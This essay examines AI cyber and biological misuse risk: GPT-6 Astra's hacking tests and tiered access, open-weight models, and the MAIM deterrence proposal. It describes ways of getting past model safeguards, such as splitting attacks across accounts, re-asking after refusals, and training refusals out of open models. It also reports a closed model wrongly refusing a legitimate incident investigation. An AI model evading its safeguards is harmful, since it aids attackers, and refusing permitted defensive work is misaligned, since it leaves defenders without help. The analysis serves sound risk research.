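A model that succeeded in 30% of attempts on the undefended network would then succeed in only about 6%. The model can also retry without limit on a simulated network, while a failed attack on a real company may alert the victim.

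OpenAI tested Astra on real software, including a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Its experts monitored the tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found a way to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

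Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results, which OpenAI also published. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 problems in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. These results seem to contradict OpenAI's own finding, though the two companies may have defined "hardened" differently. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products it attacked until their makers have fixed them.

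In a separate set of exercises by Irregular, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evading detection. The British simulation didn't test evasion, which matters most on a defended network.

Makers of industrial equipment often keep their source code secret, but this gives defenders less protection than it used to. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each of 262 such problems, Astra fully solved 99.2%.

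None of these tests involved shutting down a power grid. To keep one down for weeks, attackers would have to understand the workings of many different plants and then damage equipment that takes a long time to replace. Astra could presumably help them understand the plants, since it can read manuals as well as code. But the evidence is only that it can break into individual systems, which is the first step in an attack on a country.

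### What the public gets and what the few get

OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access within days. The public version reviews code for weaknesses and repairs them, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it refuses tasks such as writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real.

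Defenders can use that proof to decide which flaws to fix first, so *Daybreak Blue*, the tier for approved defenders, allows requests for it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For mock attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The main barrier to this kind of work is therefore getting OpenAI's approval.

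An attacker without approval can try to trick the public version. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that OpenAI had designed to fool its earlier models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra doesn't refuse, OpenAI's classifiers can still block the answer. OpenAI also found new tricks that got Astra to help with exploits, and says it has dealt with them. Four outside firms found no tricks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

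People can also split an attack into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, and it watches risky accounts across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that its safeguards may also stop honest users' long tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview in April, giving it only to selected partners for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes Daybreak as a broader scheme with several levels of access. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview had to steal it or get into a partner's account, whereas anyone who wants to misuse Astra can buy a subscription and look for a way around its safeguards.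 Anthropic also took the riskier approach in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale.

This comparison weakens OpenAI's argument from defence. It is a good reason to give Astra to defenders, but OpenAI could have done that without selling the model to everybody else. The public version does help ordinary programmers write safer code, and they write much of the software that attackers target. But most of the case for the public release has to rest on Astra's other uses.

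### The November model

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger hacking model, a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI rates it Critical too. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model solved 48.5% of the problems in a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor.

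At first, only some customers in *Daybreak Red*, the tier for professional attack-testing, could use GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI planned to extend it to every approved customer in the tier within weeks. Requests must come from approved networks by default, and OpenAI restricts help that could severely harm essential services. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

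Supervision gets harder as the group grows. If 3,000 people had access, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of abusing it or having their account stolen, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 95%.

One stolen account would not cause a blackout, because OpenAI would still be monitoring it, and even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of more advanced hacking. But a safeguard that depends on no approved account ever being misused will fail, so OpenAI has to be able to detect abuse from those accounts.

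### What a head start can do

Defenders have already used these models to fix a lot of software. OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. They also wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Most of these figures come from OpenAI itself, and reports differ on how many of the flaws have been repaired.

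Some evidence also comes from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review in which European Union agencies used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers checked 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That is encouraging, because volunteers maintain a lot of important software and have little time for false alarms. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the agency confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen.

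A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, and a computer that installs it is safe from that flaw for good. Biology has no equivalent, because people still have to manufacture and inject a vaccine after scientists have developed it.

How much a head start helps depends on whether defenders can find most of the flaws that attackers would find. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and defenders fix 90 of them. If an attacker then finds five of the original 100 at random, the chance that defenders have already fixed all five is:

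0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The attacker would still have a way in about 41% of the time. The real odds may be better for defenders, since people with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

Mozilla was already using Claude Mythos to search Firefox for flaws in April, yet OpenAI reported another 81 severe ones in November. Either the newer model found flaws the older one had missed, or some of the flaws were new. Both possibilities suggest that defenders will have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, although each search should still leave the browser harder to attack.

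### Fixes that arrive too late

In many places, finding a flaw is easier than getting the fix installed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The owners of those computers hadn't installed the fix.

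A fix can make users who are slow to install it less safe, because anyone can compare the old software with the new and work out what the flaw was. In a similar test by OpenAI, the model gets both versions of a program and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an exploit for the old version. Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI warns that some of the answers may have been in Astra's training data, but Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 flaws that became public more recently. If attackers had a model like this, a company that waits a month to update might be exposed for nearly the whole month.

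Repairs still need people. In November OpenAI added tools called Red Team and Defense Factory, which look for flaws and prepare fixes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), engineers review and test the fixes before using them. They are right to do so because a bad fix can shut down a system just as an attack can, but the review means defence can't move as fast as the models.

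The delay is worst where an attack could kill people. The computers that control a waterworks may run for twenty years or more. The operator can't restart them whenever it likes, and the company that made them may no longer exist. An AI model can identify the problem, but somebody still has to pay for new equipment and install it.

Access is also unequal. NATO, several European cyber agencies and Ukraine have OpenAI's defensive tools, while the company restricts access in countries it considers high-risk. People in those countries still benefit when OpenAI repairs software that everyone uses, but this doesn't help with flaws in equipment made and used only there. Even some approved researchers feel that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

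OpenAI has promised money for defenders who can't afford this help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on the day of Astra's release, commits $1 billion worldwide to cheaper access, training and technical support for essential services. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. If they received the entire sum, each would get:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $20,000

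This could help a small utility find its worst weaknesses, but it would not pay for a security engineer, let alone new control systems.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

An internal group of OpenAI executives reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership accepted the risk. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not say what probability would count as sufficient. A critic had argued in 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the policy is not much of a commitment if it doesn't state how sure the company has to be.

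AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its policy's requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI used this clause for Astra, and its decision to delay the model counts in its favour. But the people a cyberattack could harm, such as a family whose water comes from an old pumping station, had no part in the decision.

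### How long "a few" can last

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents restricted access as a way to gain time, arguing that defenders need the best models before attackers use similar ones on a large scale. OpenAI plans to give more users access, other companies are building models with the same skills, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to catch up. So any given level of hacking ability is unlikely to stay limited to a few supervised users for long.

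The defenders' lead could last longer than that. If defenders always get the newest models some months before attackers do, they can fix the flaws that each generation reveals. For a browser that updates itself within days, this could be fairly stable even though each restriction is temporary. Companies would have to keep giving defenders enough time to fix the flaws, and keep attackers from stealing the models in the meantime.

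For a pumping station that nobody updates, the restriction only delays the risk, because the flaws will still be there when attackers get a capable enough model. The delay is useful if the owners use it to replace old equipment, disconnect controls that don't need to be online, and train staff to run the plant by hand. When hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers could restore it by hand without first repairing the hacked software.

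## Open-weight models: a capability that cannot be withdrawn

The limits on GPT-6 Astra work because OpenAI runs every copy of it. Developers of *open-weight* models give up that control by publishing the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own or rented computers, and alter it. In a superweapon scenario, the police, DNA suppliers and hospitals are still obstacles to an attacker, but the company that made the model can no longer control how people use it.

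### What the developer gives up

In June, Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline within days and bring it back with a better filter. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once thousands of strangers have copied it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Developers permanently lose all of these options when they publish the weights.

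Developers lose an important safeguard when people run downloaded models themselves, because they can no longer monitor how the models are used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic found the scientists doing suspicious virus research because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. If those scientists had used a downloaded model, nobody would have seen their questions, and they would have had no regional block to evade.

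An open model may refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but users can train the refusals out. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August, treats this as the central problem, since anybody in the world can retrain a model that its creator taught not to hack. Researchers at RAND tested several open models and found their abilities in biology "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed models. Steph Guerra, who leads this research, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed the model's refusals. AISI's testers didn't need to remove them from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a hacking task,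 they could just ask again.

Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. The other defences still apply, but each has to stop a larger share of attempts. To stop 999 in 1,000 attempts overall, each of three independent layers would have to stop 90% of those that reach it, compared with about 82% if there were four layers.

### How a dangerous ability becomes cheap

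Building the best AI model costs more every year, while matching an existing model costs less. Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this difference. A government can keep track of the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, it has to control smaller and smaller machines over time.

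Better training methods are one cause. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the previous version, GLM-5.2, more practice at coding and hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on Z.ai's test of writing exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough money and skill can give a published model more practice in the same way, so a model that was fairly harmless at release may not stay that way.

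Running a model also gets cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. The newest open models are usually too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. An attacker would probably have to rent servers to run it, and the server owner could check who the renter was. Attackers may not need to rent servers for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research from 2025 which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best models within a year.

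Copying is faster than either. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one, which takes much less computing power than starting from scratch. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 this way, using Fable 5. Stealing the weights requires no training at all, though a state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret.

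Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls to a third each year. These numbers are invented, but after four years the cost would be:

$100,000,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ $1,200,000

A rich terrorist group could afford that. But if somebody publishes an equivalent model after six months, the group doesn't have to wait four years or train anything.

### How far behind the open models are

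Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, as measured by an index that combines many tests. This method counts a near tie as catching up, and if the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models.

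In a separate measurement of hacking, AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from February on short tasks, but on the 32-step simulated attack it got only about as far as a model from the previous November.

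AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The "four to seven months" figure is easy to mistake for an estimate about biological weapons. RAND's finding suggests that the gap in biology is small, but does not give its length in months.

Open models also won't necessarily repeat every jump on schedule. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, though The Decoder reports that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. But in August, GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, although Claude Mythos 5 was still far ahead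 of both. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between when a closed model first gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged more preparation of this kind, because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers build it and also blocks useful applications.

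Suppose that in January 2027 a company announces a closed model that can break into most water and power companies. If open models trail by the four to seven months AISI found, one might do the same between May and August. Suppose the closed model can also guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. There is no measured lag for that ability, but Epoch AI's general figures of four to six months would put an open equivalent between May and July.

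Several defences could be ready by then:

- Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in browsers, phones and other products that update themselves.
- Water and power companies can disconnect controls that don't need to be online and practise running their plants by hand.
- DNA suppliers can update their screening software and check their customers more carefully.
- Governments can buy masks, plan for full hospitals and test sewage in more places.

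Other defenses would come late. The American rules on buying synthetic DNA don't take full effect until October 2027, by which time the open model might already have been out for three to five months. Even a vaccine developed as fast as the first one for COVID-19 would take longer than the whole buffer, and nobody can start on it before knowing what the virus is. Replacing the computers in old waterworks takes years.

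So work on the slow defences has to begin before the dangerous model exists. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying open releases. She thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. If she was right, the American government let about a year and a half of it pass before issuing its DNA policy. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners, so her starting date may have been too early, but because these defences take so long, it is better to start too early than too late.

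The biosecurity specialists' estimates for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% with more capable models, give a rough idea of what a delay is worth. If an open release accounted for the whole increase, each month of delay would avoid at least this many expected deaths:

(0.015 − 0.003) ÷ 12 × 100,000 = 100

The assumption overstates the benefit of delay, since closed models with imperfect safeguards would cause some of the increase anyway. But the figure also understates the benefit by using the minimum death toll and leaving out any defences built in the extra month.

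Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She worries that somebody may find a way to make already public models much better at hacking, with almost no warning. She also thinks the chances would be poor if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

She objects that trying to block access indefinitely would become both invasive and ineffective. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little. This resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario and leads to the same sort of surveillance. Nuclear controls have been enormously expensive even without that problem, and according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Sharing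 a model's weights requires no comparable material, because they are a file.

### Why publish a powerful model?

Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models in July that officials in Washington considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Google and OpenAI soon signed. The signatories accept that open models carry real risks but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

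When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face first asked an American closed model for help, but the model's safeguards treated the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. OpenAI's scheme for approved defenders is meant to prevent such refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply, and defenders in countries where OpenAI restricts access may never get approval. Both can use an open model immediately.

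Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes further, saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, because Hugging Face has expert engineers that most hospitals lack.

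Openness has other benefits, whichever side of this argument is right. AISI's own staff need access to weights for some of their safety research. The signatories also worry about leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few providers, any of which could fail or abuse its position. That is some reason to favor openness for anyone who fears a government or company using AI to dominate everyone else.

A developer can also argue that its particular model adds little danger. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 on the day OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, reports the results of training gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level for biological risk. Training the model this way is a much better test than checking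 whether it refuses bad requests, because it estimates what an attacker could turn the model into. But the test only covers the methods OpenAI had in 2025, and attackers can use later ones.

### One release for everybody

In a July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He argues that a capable enough model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending against the virus could take years even in the best case. The argument suits Anthropic, which sells closed models, just as open models suit Nvidia, which sells the chips people run them on.

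An open release also takes the decision away from every other developer. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the tenth company mistakenly releases the weights of a dangerous model, neither it nor the nine careful companies can undo the mistake. If a closed model adds 0.1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its maker notices and withdraws it after three weeks, the added risk is about 1 in 17,000. If nobody can withdraw the model, the added risk over twenty years is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰).

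That second figure overstates the effect of one release, because other developers would have reached the same ability anyway. Releasing a model four months before the next equivalent one mainly brings the danger forward by four months, which leaves four months less to prepare. This is a strong reason to delay a dangerous release but a weaker reason to ban it permanently, unless defence is impossible or nearly all other developers can be persuaded to hold back too.

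Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in every country, rather than a ban on open models as a category. He points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists. He doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If developers may not publish it until it passes, this amounts to a ban on open models with dangerous abilities, and some of the letter's signatories would presumably object.

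Compulsory testing would also need the cooperation of China, which makes most of the leading open models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" the day after Kimi K3 came out, though he also warned about AI in the same speech. In the United States, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Governments can still limit who buys advanced chips, but Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that such controls work only at the right chokepoints.

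### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company admitted it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once it released the weights.

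Z.ai deserves credit for the delay, but two weeks is about 12% of a four-month buffer, which is long enough to warn some software makers but too short to prepare a water company. Before the weights came out, Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that the release would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI, where Brockman is president, had signed the letter in favour of open weights three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible because the signatories opposed a prohibition, not caution about a particular model, so the letter settles little about any one release.

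More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of serious harm. He argued that the model had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, so the people who had predicted disaster if such a model became public seemed to be wrong. Many critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a rush that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

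The rush of disclosures in October doesn't prove him wrong, because defenders disclose flaws too, and Lambert gives no evidence that open models caused it. The quiet weeks before it are also weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed models. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The world may not yet have seen what happens when anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview.

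GLM-5.3 is already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's researchers used it on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned a fix into a working attack that needed a single click, for about $1,000 per attack. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, and Mozilla can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

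When learning from a release works as intended, somebody finds a way to misuse the model, the damage is limited, and defenders adjust before the next one arrives. But if a model helps people make a contagious virus, the first clear sign of misuse might be an epidemic, and by then everyone who wanted the model would already have a copy.

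## A decisive weapon held by one state

Open-weight models are dangerous because they give everyone the same abilities. A government that kept its best AI to itself would avoid that problem, but it might use the AI to build a weapon that no other country could counter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival governments would try to stop such a project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

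No world police force exists to stop one government from attacking another, even if every country involved is well governed and policed at home, with soldiers who obey the government and AI systems that obey the soldiers. This lack of global enforcement is the second feature of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition.

### Two tiers of dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a superweapon could give a state.

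*Subnuclear dominance* would let a state subdue its rivals even though they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, from advanced drones, or from exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. GPT-6 Astra's test results fall far short of these capabilities.

A country attacked like this would lose its power and water but keep its missiles. The attacker would have to guess how much damage the country would accept before firing those missiles, and a wrong guess could turn a "subnuclear" attack into a nuclear war.

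A *strategic monopoly* would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after an attack. AI might undermine this by tracking submarines in a newly "transparent ocean" and by locating the missile launchers that countries move around to keep them safe. Missile defences could then shoot down any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

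All of this would have to work extremely well. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and missile defences stop 90% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 warheads

Five warheads could kill millions of people. Even if defences had a 99% chance of stopping each of 50 warheads, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War but never achieved an impenetrable shield.

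"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so its owner might have an advantage like that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. That is possible, but nobody has built the technology. A government that doubts the claim may still worry that its rival believes it.

### Safe first strike

Bostrom uses the Cold War to show how technology can push ordinary leaders towards catastrophe. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike capability, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on attacking first in a crisis.

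In the "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and the weapons so fragile that one explosion would destroy other weapons over a wide area. Whichever side struck first would survive fairly unharmed, or at least believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have a reason to attack because it knew the other had the same reason.

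He calls this a *Type-2a vulnerability*, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Easy nukes are dangerous because a few very unusual people would use them. A safe first strike is dangerous because normal people might. If only one leader in a million would ever launch such an attack, the chance that one of them governs any of the nine nuclear states is roughly 1 in 100,000. But suppose that in a severe crisis, each of two ordinary leaders has a 10% chance of deciding that it is safer to go first:

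1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

DNA screening and account monitoring don't help here, because the attacker is a government. A better defense is to make a first strike pointless, as the submarines did, though this can backfire. Bostrom notes that enough hardened missile silos could protect one side's weapons, but such a large arsenal would also threaten the other side with a first strike.

The possible death toll is also much larger than in the attacks by small groups. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, most of them from famine. The figure depends heavily on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. If it is right, AI would have to add only a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of such a war to match the 10,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's example of bioterrorism:

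10,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002

Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI adds to the chance of nuclear war, but it is hard to be confident that the figure is below 1 in 500,000.

### Before the weapon exists

A decisive weapon can cause a war before anyone has built it. If a government expects its rival to become unbeatable in two years, it may see this year as its last chance to act. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

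The United States decided against an attack, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war. So a state that fears losing its chance to attack doesn't always attack, and waiting can turn out well. But a strategic monopoly would put other states at its holder's mercy, and China's first bomb didn't threaten to do that to the United States.

Suppose a government thinks that waiting carries a 30% chance of permanent domination by its rival, while attacking the rival's computing centres now carries a 10% chance of a major war. If its leaders think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will attack. The attack would carry the same risk of war even if the 30% estimate was badly wrong and the rival's project would never have produced a weapon.

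The leading state could promise never to abuse its power, but its rivals would have trouble checking the promise, and its future leaders might not keep it. The rivals would also have reason to stop the project because an AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace if governments manage it well. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They argue that the major powers are already in this situation, because advanced AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage.

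To detect the project, intelligence agencies watch rival developers by hacking their messages and their employees' phones. According to the proposal, one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to do this at most companies.

**Threaten sabotage.** A government makes it known that it won't let a dangerous project finish. Its options form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
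2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, quietly spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the first three would usually be enough.

Sabotage deters only if the target stays vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They also doubt that fortification would work. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers would still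 be a threat afterwards.

To control escalation, each side should know in advance the steps by which a conflict could escalate, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Countries should build large data centres far from cities, in case somebody bombs one. They should also let inspectors confirm that a data centre is only running ordinary services. An AI inspector might examine secret code and report only whether the site was following the rules, though this is still speculative.

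The standoff is meant to be temporary. It would give governments time and a motive to agree on inspections and perhaps on jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it from space and would act before it was finished.

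### Would the threat work?

Detection is harder than the first step suggests. Satellites can spot a huge data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Spies might be able to find out at a company with thousands of employees, but a small military team that avoids phones and commercial software would be much harder to watch. The proposed answer is to add inspections, and the threat of sabotage gives rivals some leverage to demand them. Inspections could work between governments that expect to gain from them, but they are weakest against a government determined to hide something.

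It is also unclear when a project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. The best candidate for a red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They distinguish this from research where AI assists people, but a company might hand over 50% of the work, then 80%, then 95%, without any obvious moment when its rivals should act. A nuclear test is much easier to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty by listing the definition of thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which need continual adjustment and have no final solution.

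Dispersed computing would weaken the threat further. If a developer trains a model at twenty sites, saboteurs have more targets to find, and the project may survive the loss of several. Once training is finished, copies of the model can be stored anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the largest projects still needing enormous concentrations of chips, and they suggest AI inspections for a future in which projects need fewer. But the cost of matching a given ability falls every year, so sabotage is more useful against the first state to reach a dangerous ability than against later ones.

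Sabotage could start a war. Some of the power plants that supply data centres also supply homes and hospitals, so attacking them, the third rung of the escalation ladder, could look like a wider cyberattack on infrastructure. Publishing the ladder and building data centres in remote places would reduce misunderstandings, but only if each side knows who did what. Covert attacks are attractive partly because AI training often fails for innocent reasons, which hides the saboteur. The victim may therefore mistake sabotage for a bug and learn nothing about the threat, or blame a bug on sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

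The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a further weakness. A state that starts a nuclear war can lose its cities, but one that loses a training run can try again. If sabotage stops 90% of attempts and the developer makes seven independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Rivals could raise the price by threatening something more valuable than the project, but then they are on the top rung of the ladder.

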